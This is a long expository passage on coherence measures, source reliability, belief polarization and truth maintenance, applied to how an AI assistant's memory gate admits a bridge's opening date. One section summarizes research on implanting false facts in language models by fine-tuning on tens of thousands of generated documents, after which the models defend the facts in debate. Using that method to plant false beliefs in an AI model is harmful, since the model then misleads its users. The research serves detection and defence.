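So far the pages have all said exactly the same thing. To ask whether more coherence means more truth when claims differ, philosophers need a measure of coherence. Two simple ones have been especially influential. Relative overlap, which Olsson and David Glass proposed independently, is

P(all the claims are true) / P(at least one is true)

Tomoji Shogenji's measure is

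P(all the claims are true) / product of the claims' separate probabilities

A Shogenji score of 1 means that the claims are as likely to be true together as they would be if they were unrelated. A higher score means that they support one another. In the table, the bridge opened in one of ten equally probable years.

| What two pages say | Probability that both are true | Relative overlap | Shogenji |
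|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1931 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Both say 1930 to 1932 | 30% | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says 1929 to 1931, the other 1931 to 1933 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| One says 1931, the other 1936 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The probability that both claims are true is not a good measure of coherence, since it can be 10% both for two pages that agree completely and for two that only partly overlap. The other two measures distinguish those cases. Relative overlap gives all complete agreement the same score, while Shogenji's measure scores agreement on an exact year higher than agreement on a less precise date. Olsson suggests that relative overlap measures how well claims agree, and Shogenji's measure how striking the agreement is.

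Olsson also gives a case where relative overlap is a poor guide to truth. In one scenario, two people watch a die roll and both report a one. In the other, 99 people report a one and the hundredth person reports "one or two". Relative overlap falls from 1 in the first scenario to 0.5 in the second, but anyone would be more confident in the second that the die landed on one. Shogenji's measure avoids this problem because its score rises with each agreeing report. Philosophers have proposed many other measures but have not agreed on any.

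### Why a more coherent set can look less probable

Coherence is truth-conducive if more of it makes a set of claims more probable, other things equal. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that it could not be. People often make a story more coherent by adding a claim that explains the rest. But the added claim could itself be false, so the longer story can't be more probable than the shorter one.

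In the usual example, Jane says that an animal called Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. The three claims together are more coherent than the first two, but they can't be more probable, since they include the first two.

Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities. The listener knows what Jane, Carl and Rick reported, so the comparison should take their reports into account. Suppose that before anyone spoke, there was a 49% chance that Tweety was a bird that could fly, a 49% chance that it was some other animal that couldn't, and a 1% chance that it was a flying animal other than a bird. That leaves a 1% chance that it was a flightless bird, and nine tenths of that 1% is the chance that it was a penguin. The reports are independent,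 and each has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Claims | Shogenji | Before any reports | Given a report of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, can't fly | 0.04 | 1% | 9% |
| Bird, can't fly, penguin | 4 | 0.9% | 48% |

Rick's report supports both of the other claims, so it makes the longer story five times as probable as the shorter one had been. A report from another source that the bridge had no footway until 1936 could support the register's 1931 date in the same way, because it would explain why people on foot still paid for the ferry.

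### Two impossibility proofs

The reply shows that Klein and Warfield's argument fails, but it doesn't show that coherence is truth-conducive. Philosophers then asked whether coherence is truth-conducive under favorable conditions, when the reports are independent and each has some credibility. According to two proofs, it isn't, on any measure of coherence.

Bovens and Hartmann consider several sources that are equally reliable, each reporting one claim. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is, and so on. Let *x* be 1 divided by the sources' likelihood ratio. For three claims, the probability that all are true given the reports is

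*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³)

They then compare two sets of three claims. The middle columns give the prior probability of each number of false claims.

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if likelihood ratio is 10 | All true, if likelihood ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

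The second set is more probable if the sources are good, and the first is more probable if they are poor. Good sources rarely make two mistakes in three reports, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more probable in the first set. Poor sources often make two mistakes, and the second set has a high probability of containing two false claims.

A coherence measure depends only on the claims, so it must rank the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are. Ranking the first set higher is wrong when the sources are good, and ranking the second higher is wrong when they are poor. The proof gives both sets equally reliable sources and the same prior probability, 5%, that all the claims are true. With only two claims in each set, these conditions prevent the reversal for the measures Bovens and Hartmann considered. They compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that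 no voting system can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. They respond by denying that every two sets can be ranked by coherence.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, finds a similar reversal when two sources say exactly the same thing. In this model, each source is either fully reliable or a guesser, and nobody knows which. A guesser makes a claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior, so it gives a year with a 10% prior 10% of the time. The figures below come from applying Olsson's formula to two pairs of pages from the earlier table.

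| Chance that each page is reliable | Both say 1931 (prior 10%) | Both say 1930 to 1932 (prior 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

Two guessers will both say 1931 only 1% of the time, but both will give the three-year range 9% of the time. Agreement on the exact year is therefore less likely to happen by luck, which matters most when the pages have a good chance of being reliable. When the pages are probably guesses, the exact year's lower prior probability matters more.

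Olsson proves that the problem affects any measure that scores some cases of complete agreement higher than others. For any such measure, one can choose a chance of reliability that makes a more coherent case less probable than a less coherent one. Relative overlap is an exception only because it gives every case of complete agreement a score of 1, so it can't be used to rank them. The proof holds fixed the chance that the sources are reliable but lets the claim's prior probability vary. Olsson argues that the prior is too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" that should stay equal. For example, Shogenji's score for two identical reports is 1 divided by the prior.

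### Replies to the proofs

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, offer several ways to avoid the impossibility result. One is to treat any two sets whose ranking reverses in this way as equally coherent. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that neither set can be ranked higher. But a gate using a measure with many ties would often be unable to choose between two sets.

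Another option is to hold fixed the prior probability of each claim. For two claims, this works with both measures above, because only the probability that both are true can still vary. For larger sets, Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample but had no proof that none existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that holding enough other things fixed will make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

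They also point out that the proofs depend on the definition of a witness's reliability, and that a different definition might prevent the reversals. But this wouldn't make agreement informative about untested sources, because the gate would still need evidence of how reliable those sources are.

Staffan Angere used computer simulations to test how often higher coherence comes with higher probability, rather than whether it always does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it did in most cases for almost all the established measures of coherence, though some measures did better than others. This supports using coherence as a rule of thumb. How often it would work for a county's bridge records depends on whether those records resemble the simulated cases.

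Coherence might also be evidence about the sources. Schubert and Olsson (2012) note in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* that they had earlier shown that, in a variety of situations, a higher Shogenji score makes the sources more likely to be reliable. In the model with guessers, if each page starts with a 50% chance of being reliable, one report leaves that chance at 50%. A second page that agrees on 1931 raises it to 85%, while agreement on the three-year range raises it to only 68%. If the pages start at 10%, the figures are 17% and 12%. The more precise agreement is better evidence of reliability in both cases, even though it made the claim itself less probable in one of them.

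This helps explain why truth discovery, which also infers accuracy from agreement, can work without known facts. But Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proves that no coherence measure, including Shogenji's, has this property in general. The inference also needs the 50% or the 10% as a starting point. If it were certain that both pages were guessing, their agreement would not make it any less certain.

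### Discarding evidence that lowers coherence

A gate can also reject new evidence because it would make the system's beliefs less coherent. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* begins with two cases from physics. In 2011, the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos traveling faster than light. Many physicists suspected an error because the result conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty fiber-optic connection. In the other case, the value Robert Millikan published for the electron's charge in 1913 was slightly wrong because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values but played down the ones that differed from Millikan's, which delayed the correction for decades.

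Trpin and Justin built a simulation to test when this kind of filtering helps. The simulated world has a few related events, such as clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. An agent knows which events affect which, but not the exact probabilities. It starts with estimates that are off by a random amount up to a set limit, and receives 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. An ordinary agent updates its estimates with all of them. A filtering agent first works out the most probable state of the world, such as "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet", and how coherent that state is. It then repeats this with the updated estimates, and discards the whole batch of observations if coherence has dropped.

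The researchers corrupted the evidence in two ways. With random noise, each recorded value had some chance of being flipped between true and false. With systematic bias, some observations came from a false version of the world, as if a sprinkler company had played down the effect of rain. The table shows how much closer the filtering agent finished to the true probabilities, averaged over 30 runs and measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. A negative number in the table means that filtering left the agent further from the true probabilities.

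| Corrupted evidence | Starting estimates off by up to 0.05 | Starting estimates off by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% random noise | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 15% random noise | +0.24 | −0.05 |
| 5% random noise | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% biased | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 5% biased | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The filter helped most when the evidence was very noisy and the agent's beliefs were already good, but it hurt when the evidence was mostly sound and the agent had a lot to learn. It almost never helped against bias, and in some runs it admitted misleading evidence and rejected good evidence, so the agent's beliefs moved away from the truth. Results were similar across three measures of coherence and in runs of 500 rounds. In a larger world with eight kinds of event, the gains and losses were bigger.

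It is less clear that coherence caused the gains. Random flipping distorts frequencies in a way that more data can't correct. If an event happens 10% of the time and 30% of the records are flipped, it will appear to happen 34% of the time. An agent with nearly correct beliefs does well by not learning from such records, and Trpin and Justin attribute the filter's benefit to its conservatism. They did not include an agent that ignored all the evidence, a comparison that would have shown how much the coherence check added.

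For the roads department, the filter would make most sense if the store were already accurate and new entries came from a scanner that misread digits at random. It would be a bad choice if clerks had often written down the contract year, because that error is systematic. It would also keep out records that could correct a wrong ferry date already in the store, as happened with Millikan's value.

### Counting pages at the gate

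A gate can't use either coherence measure to determine whether the ten pages that appeared this morning are independent. If ten reports give the same year, and that year had a prior probability of one in ten, Shogenji's measure gives them a score of a billion whether ten people researched the date or nine of them copied the tenth. Yet the date's probability is 99% in the first case and 18% in the second.

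Even a small doubt about whether sources are independent matters a great deal. Suppose again that a page gives 1931 with probability 0.6 if the date is true and 0.3 if it is false, but with a 1% chance that all the pages took their date from one source. Suppose also that every page the assistant consults gives 1931.

| Pages consulted | Probability of 1931 if certainly independent | With a 1% chance of a single origin |
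|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 47% | 45% |
| 5 | 78% | 63% |
| 10 | 99% | 31% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 18% |

After five pages, further agreement makes the date *less* probable. Even if 1931 were correct, ten independent pages of this quality would all give it only 0.6% of the time. When all ten do, copying becomes the better explanation, and ten copies provide no more evidence than one report. The effect is weaker when good pages rarely get the date wrong. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.45, the date would still be 89% probable after ten pages agreed.

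A gate that admits a claim once it appears on a fixed number of pages ignores whether those pages share an origin and how reliable each origin is. It would do better to use whatever provenance is available to count separate origins, and to give each origin a likelihood ratio based on similar sources that somebody has checked. If no similar sources have been checked, there are no grounds for choosing any particular ratio, however many pages make the claim.

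The assistant can still use the agreement to decide what to check next. It could store the ten reports without asserting the date, and ask the archivist to check what the same pages say about a few other bridges. The results would show how accurate the pages are, and any shared mistakes would suggest copying.

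## How false beliefs that support one another form and persist

While the ten pages wait for the archivist, the assistant could judge them by their content, trusting a page more if its date matches what the assistant already believes and less if it doesn't. This is useful when no page has a track record, but it can make an early mistake permanent. The result may be a coherent false cluster, a set of false claims that support one another and so pass a test of fit. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the store has entries stating that it opened in 1936, that the ferry ran until then, and that the mayor cut the ribbon that summer. Each entry would count in favor of admitting the others.

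The alternative-systems objection to coherentism implies that false beliefs can support one another. Simulations show how a system that aims only at accuracy can develop a cluster of such beliefs, either by distrusting sources that disagree with it or by forgetting evidence that doesn't fit.

### Losing trust in sources that disagree

In what psychologists call expectation-based updating, people judge a source by whether its reports match their current beliefs. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of Anna, who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. It seems reasonable for her to think the claim slightly more probable than before and to trust the acquaintance less. Experiments suggest that people do something like this.

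Olsson published a mathematical version in 2011. Let *b* be the probability of a claim and *M* the expected accuracy of a source. When the source asserts the claim, its new probability is

*Mb* / (*Mb* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes's rule with a likelihood ratio of *M*/(1 − *M*). The model also revises its estimate of the source. It starts with a weight on every possible accuracy *x* from 0 to 100%, and multiplies each weight by

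*xb* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *b*)

which is the probability that a source of that accuracy would make the report. If the claim looks improbable, the low accuracies gain weight.

Suppose the assistant considers only two dates, 1931 and 1936, and gives each a probability of 50%. Its sources are the hobbyist and the county archive. Nobody has checked either source, so the assistant starts by giving both an expected accuracy of two thirds. The hobbyist posts the wrong date, 1936, three times. By the third post, the assistant gives 1936 a probability of 90% and has raised the hobbyist's expected accuracy to 75%.

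Then the archive supplies a document that gives 1931. With *b* at 0.097 and *M* at 0.667, the probability of 1931 rises to 18%, and the archive's expected accuracy falls to 54%. A second such document raises the probability only to 20% and lowers the expected accuracy to 47%. Because the archive is now expected to be wrong more often than right, every further document that gives 1931 lowers the probability of 1931.

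| Archive documents giving 1931 | Probability of 1931 | Archive's expected accuracy | Probability of 1931 if trust stays at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 54% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 3 | 18% | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 35% | 67% |

An assistant that never revised its trust in the sources would admit 1931 at the 60% gate after four documents. An assistant that does revise its trust moves further from the truth after the third and fourth documents. The order of the reports also matters with expectation-based updating. After three reports from each source, 1931 ends at 18% if the hobbyist reported first and at 82% if the archive did. With fixed trust, the two dates end up equally probable in either order.

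The mistake then spreads to other claims. Suppose the hobbyist says the ferry closed in 1936, the archive says 1931, and the assistant again starts with even odds. Using the accuracies it assigns to the two sources after three reports from each, it gives 1936 a probability of 81%. The wrong closing date fits the wrong opening date, and together they start a cluster of false beliefs in the store.

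The assistant could avoid this error by keeping every report and recalculating from the start. Merdes and colleagues explain that each report links two unknowns, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source, because either the archive is right about 1931 or it is a poor source. Updating one report at a time, with separate figures for the claim and the source, loses that link. With the full recalculation, three reports from each source would make the two dates equally likely, whatever order the reports came in, and a fourth from the archive would raise the probability of 1931 to 56%.

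Merdes and colleagues doubt that people could remember every report in this way. They also object that, under this method, the initial estimate of a source's accuracy keeps its influence no matter how many reports arrive. An assistant that records each report's source can at least store every report easily.

### Simulated agents, alone and in networks

The example has an unlucky start, so it doesn't show how much harm the method does on average. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested the method on simulated agents that each judged one claim from ten reports by a single source. Merdes and colleagues report that agents who revised their trust in the source ended up about as accurate as agents who kept it fixed at two thirds. When agents started with even odds on the claim, neither kind could recognize a source that was usually wrong. Such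 a source's reports mostly agree with one another, and an agent that starts with some trust takes that agreement as a sign of reliability.

Telling the agents how often such claims were true improved their estimates of the source's reliability much more than their accuracy about the claim. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all false, the agents practically ignored the reports. An assistant with a store full of confident entries could ignore reports in the same way.

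In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) let groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents talk to one another about a claim. Each agent started with even odds on the claim. Over 50 steps, the agents occasionally received evidence from the world, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and heard from neighbors who had become confident. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated, so the researchers could separate the effect of talking from the effect of the evidence.

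Revising trust again made little difference to average accuracy, but it increased polarization. The researchers counted a group as polarized if at least one agent was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure it was false. Among the shadows, only those that revised their trust ever polarized. Communication increased polarization for both kinds of agent, and combining it with trust revision could increase polarization by more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks also polarized more often.

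These agents had no biases and no motive besides accuracy. Those that became certain of a falsehood had received unlucky evidence early on. Agents with fixed trust could polarize too, because they treated their neighbors' opinions as independent when the neighbors had been listening to one another. A department running several assistants that share conclusions should therefore address both problems by scoring sources on checked outcomes and having the assistants pass on the original evidence along with their conclusions.

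### Forgetting what does not fit

An assistant with limited memory can also build a cluster of false beliefs without distrusting anyone, if it keeps the entries that fit. Singer, Bramson and colleagues modeled this in *Rational social and political polarization* (2018) with 50 agents discussing one question. Each of 500 possible reasons supported one side with a certain strength. Agents believed whichever side their remembered reasons favored in total, and at every step one agent shared a reason with all the others. In the main version, each agent could remember only seven reasons and had to forget one whenever it learned an eighth.

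The researchers compared agents that followed three different rules for forgetting, as well as agents with unlimited memory. In one version the agents only talked, and in another each also received a new reason from the outside world at every step. The table shows the average time until all the agents held the same reasons.

| What agents forget | Discussion only | With outside reasons |
|---|---|---|
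| Nothing | Over 61,000 steps | About 370 steps |
| A random reason | 3,633 steps | Almost never agreed |
| The weakest reason | 794 steps | 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against their current view | Agreed in 36 of 1,000 runs | Agreed in none of 1,000 runs |

Agents who forgot reasons that didn't fit their view usually split into two camps, each with its own set of reasons. Outside evidence made the split worse because it gave each camp stronger reasons to keep and more opposing ones to discard. Even when agents could remember half of 100 reasons, 68% of groups polarized through discussion alone and 82% did with outside evidence.

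Singer and colleagues argue that forgetting by fit is nevertheless rational. In their example, adapted here to the bridge, an agent can hold only four reasons. It has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for 1936, and of strength 6 and 8 for 1931, so it slightly favors 1931. It then learns a reason of strength 5 for 1936, so it now favors 1936 by 18 to 14, but it has to forget one reason. If it forgets the weakest, it loses the reason it just learned and returns to 1931, even though it knows its full evidence doesn't support that date. It avoids this if it forgets the weakest reason for 1931 instead.

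The agent also counts each new reason before deciding what to forget, unlike a person who dismisses unwelcome evidence on sight. But it can still go wrong, as continuing the example shows. The agent now favors 1936 by 18 to 8. Suppose it learns a reason of strength 9 for 1931. The total is then 18 to 17, so the agent still favors 1936 and forgets the reason of strength 8 for 1931. Its memory now supports 1936 by 18 to 9, although all the reasons it has ever learned, including those it forgot, support 1931 by 23 to 18.

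A program could avoid this by storing one extra number, a running total of the reasons it has discarded on each side. The agents in the model keep no such total. An AI agent rarely runs out of disk space, but its language model can take only a limited amount of input at once. A retrieval step that preferred entries agreeing with the current answer could have the same effect as forgetting the others.

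In *Don't forget forgetting*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that how agents forget can affect a group's results as much as how they share information. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin gave agents with no memory limit the coherence filter that they also tested on noisy evidence, but here the agents start out misinformed and the evidence improves.

Ten agents began with beliefs that matched a misleading source, and at first received all their observations from it. The chance of getting a misleading observation then fell by one percentage point each round, so every observation was accurate from round 100 onward. Ordinary agents reliably came to hold accurate beliefs. The beliefs of the agents that filtered by coherence hardly changed after round 100 and were still far from accurate at round 300. These agents did better on average in networks where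 all agents could talk to one another, and better when they used Shogenji's measure of coherence than when they used relative overlap.

However, Justin and Trpin always made the misleading source more coherent than the truth. They defend this by noting that conspiracy theories often give simpler and neater explanations than the evidence does, but they did not test a less coherent misleading source, which the agents might have learned to reject. Their setup is realistic for the roads department when the true records are messy, as they would be if the bridge opened in 1931 and the ferry really did run until 1936.

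### Models trained on consistent errors

A gate that uses a language model to judge whether a claim is plausible also depends on what the model learned in training. If training removed errors by itself, the model's general knowledge would be fairly safe to check claims against. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether it does in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

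In one set of problems the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 in one place and making an unrelated slip in another. In the other set, every problem of a given type contained the same mistake, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*. Right and wrong answers were equally frequent, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would be equally likely to produce either.

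The usual way to measure preference is to compare the right answer with one wrong answer, but this exaggerates. Suppose there are twelve possible wrong answers, which was the average in this experiment. A model with no preference might give the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%, and the right answer would then win every comparison. Krestnikov instead divides the probability of the right answer by the total for the right answer and all the possible wrong ones:

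P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(each wrong answer))

A model that reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors | One consistent false rule | Consistent rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
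| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The 86-million-parameter model modestly preferred right answers to random errors. It scored 77.6% when right answers were compared with the single error that had appeared in training. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they preferred errors, because small models spread probability over answers they have never seen, and the scoring counts all of those against the right answer. On a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest model still scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%.

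No model tended to assign a higher probability to the right answer when the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule. The scores were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong answers were a little shorter on average and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among answers of equal length, the scores were close to 50%.

Being outnumbered also hurt correct solutions more when the errors were consistent. In another set of problems, a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and the smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs. When each correct solution came with four random errors, the 86-million-parameter model still gave correct answers a 36% share, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. Shared errors have the same advantage in truth discovery.

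Right answers sometimes do better than consistent errors. Krestnikov also tried a rule that added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. Right answers then got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and the answers were almost equal in length. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this rule did worse than right answers when the others did not.

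Krestnikov's results count against the original explanation, which was compression. A model that predicts text well has in effect found a compact description of it. One correct rule can describe thousands of right answers, and a consistent false rule can be just as compact, but random errors have to be memorized one at a time. If compression were the reason, models should resist a false rule more strongly as its description gets longer. Krestnikov increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, and at 86 million parameters the share of right answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3% instead of rising.

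A second experiment, with up to ten competing false rules, had seemed to support compression because correct answers won more and more of the pairwise comparisons. But their share of the total probability did not rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

Predictability fits the results better. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the training sets differed in how the program chose among them. When the program chose at random, right answers got a share of about 55% to 57%. When one visible digit in the problem determined the choice, so that a model could learn the pattern, their share was only 43% to 45%. Even then, the right answer usually beat the wrong answer that the digit selected, getting 65% against it in the 474-million-parameter model. The lower share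 may mean that these models were less sure of the right answer, not that they had adopted the false system.

None of these models had a store or a gate, and the largest is small by current standards. The experiments therefore do not directly show whether a false date in a database will survive, but they give a designer reason to doubt that training will have removed consistent errors from the model that judges whether new claims fit. The models also did not favor true paragraphs over altered ones when Krestnikov used ordinary text from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo".

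### Implanted facts

A false belief is more dangerous if the model uses it in its reasoning and defends it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had another model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

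One implanted false fact was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether the wrong temperature affected its work. They also told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the mistake in a text, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Most of the implanted facts survived these tests. In the debates, the trained model often argued back with details from the invented world, as one would expect if its false beliefs supported one another.

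The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found almost no relation between how long it reasoned and whether it stuck to them. Once the model had settled on a belief early in its reasoning, it rarely revised it.

Training instilled plausible false beliefs more easily than implausible ones. Models readily accepted false claims about recent events, as well as technical errors such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were brittle. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that a model gave the false answer before training predicted how well the training worked, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most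 tests. Fit with existing knowledge therefore gave some protection against absurd claims, but much less against believable ones, such as a bridge opening five years late.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model accepted the false facts about equally often. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the invented world and stated the false fact directly. The model also applied the fact more widely when it was trained on many kinds of document rather than paraphrases of one text. So in this experiment agreement among the documents affected what the model learned, while signs of who had written them had almost no effect. A source's track record could not have had an effect, because the documents gave no way to check one.

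The researchers also tried to create each belief through instructions in the model's input, without any training, which is the closest of their tests to agent memory. The model used the false fact in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, even though the researchers had written the instructions to be as convincing as possible. An ordinary false entry in agent memory would be less forceful, so it may be easier to correct by argument than a belief learned in training, though it causes harm before anyone challenges it. An operator can also delete an entry, whereas a trained belief is spread through the model's weights.

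A model can retain internal signs that a belief was implanted. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from implanted false ones in a smaller model. The probes caught most of the false statements but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. An assistant most needs a store for facts about such later events, because the model has no knowledge of its own to compare them with.

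### Searching for truth by consistency

Those probes learned from labeled examples. Other researchers have tried to find what a model takes to be true without any labels, using only the fact that truths are consistent with one another. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, the method feeds the model one version answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability from the model's internal activity. The training minimizes

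(P(yes) + P(no) − 1)² + min(P(yes), P(no))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertain answers. A probe that always answers 50% scores 0.25, while one that gives 100% to one version and 0% to the other scores 0, the best possible score. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

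But many things besides truth come in consistent pairs. If the hobbyist says the bridge opened in 1936, he or she also denies that it didn't. A probe that tracked the hobbyist's opinions would therefore score a perfect 0, as would one that tracked the opposite of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that probes can learn things other than truth in practice. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each text, the probe could learn to detect which word was there. When they added the opinion of a character named Alice, it could learn to predict her opinion.

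Internal coherence maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), uses more of the model's knowledge. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it subtracts points for logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. In their experiments, models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels, both on a test of common misconceptions and at checking answers to school mathematics problems.

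That is impressive for a method that never sees a correct answer, but it only works if the model can already draw the distinction the researchers want well. When Wen and colleagues tried to label poems by an arbitrary preference for those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The score does not favor the intended distinction over another that makes the labels equally predictable.

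If a model was trained on more web pages than county records, the easiest pattern for it to predict in bridge dates might be whether they match local websites. Labels based on that pattern would be consistent but would include the hobbyist's errors. The archivist could detect this by checking a sample of the labels, especially for bridges where the websites and county records disagree.

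## How a system withdraws a claim it has admitted

If the archivist finds that a stored date is wrong, the assistant has to withdraw it, along with any conclusions it drew from it. How well the assistant can do this affects how strict it should be about admitting claims. The earlier threshold of 60% is right if admitting a false claim does 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, say 3 units to 2. If the assistant could catch half its false entries before they did any harm, the average harm of a false admission would fall to 1.5 units and the threshold to 1.5/3.5, or 43%. The register's 1931 date, at 49%, would then pass. But if false entries led to so many untraceable conclusions that the average harm rose to 8 units, the threshold would be 80%, and the hobbyist's 1936 date, at 67%, would fail.

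Withdrawing too much is also harmful. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, give an example with three projects: a piece of software, an audit, and a joint release that needs both. On their scale, a plan that is wrong about everything has a loss of 1. When a notice invalidates the audit, an agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 0.25. If it corrects the audit entry and the release that depends on it, the loss is 0. If it clears the entries for both the audit and the software, the loss is 0.125, because half the time it repeats finished work. To correct only the affected entries, the agent has to know that the release depends on the audit and the software does not.

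### Doyle's truth-maintenance system

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program, called a truth-maintenance system, that keeps track of such dependencies. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a simplified version. The system works alongside a second program, which does the reasoning and reports each inference to it. Every claim is a node, labeled "in" if the system currently believes it and "out" if it doesn't. An "out" label means only that the system has no adequate reason to believe the claim, which may still be true.

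The reasons are called justifications. Each has an in-list of nodes that must be in, an out-list of nodes that must be out, and a conclusion. The justification for the register's date looks like this:

- **In-list:** "the register gives 1931" and "the register is reliable"
- **Out-list:** empty
- **Conclusion:** "the bridge opened in 1931"

"The register gives 1931" is a premise, so both its lists are empty and it is always in. "The register is reliable" is an assumption, with an empty in-list and an out-list that contains "the register is discredited". The system therefore treats the register as reliable until it has a reason to believe the register is discredited.

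The labels must meet two conditions: if the lists of any justification are satisfied, its conclusion must be in, and every node that is in must have a supporting argument that doesn't depend on the node itself. Sometimes more than one set of labels meets both conditions. For example, if the assistant believes 1931 unless 1936 is in, and 1936 unless 1931 is in, it can hold either date but not both. Doyle's program tries to choose the labels closest to the ones it already had.

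### Discrediting the register

Suppose the assistant has two sources for the 1930s, the register and the toll ledger, and assumes both are reliable. It then receives a note that a flood ruined the register's pages for that decade.

| Claim | What justifies it | Register discredited | Ledger discredited too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register gives 1931 | Premise | In | In |
| Tolls began in 1931 | The ledger's entry, if the ledger is reliable | In | Out |
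| The bridge opened in 1931 | The register's entry, if the register is reliable; or the tolls | In | Out |
| The inspection was due in 2021 | The 1931 opening and the ninety-year rule | In | Out |
| A bus route crossed from 1932 | The register's entry, if the register is reliable | Out | Out |
| Buses crossed the year after opening | The 1931 opening and the 1932 bus route | Out | Out |

Because of the note, the system labels "the register is discredited" as "in". It then labels the assumption "out" and disables every justification that used it. Next, it looks for other support. The tolls still justify the opening date, so that date and the inspection date stay "in". Nothing else justifies the bus route, so the system labels it "out", along with the claim about the year after opening.

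If a second note explains that the flood damaged a different volume, the system withdraws the first note and restores the earlier labels. It kept the justifications, so nobody has to derive the claims again.

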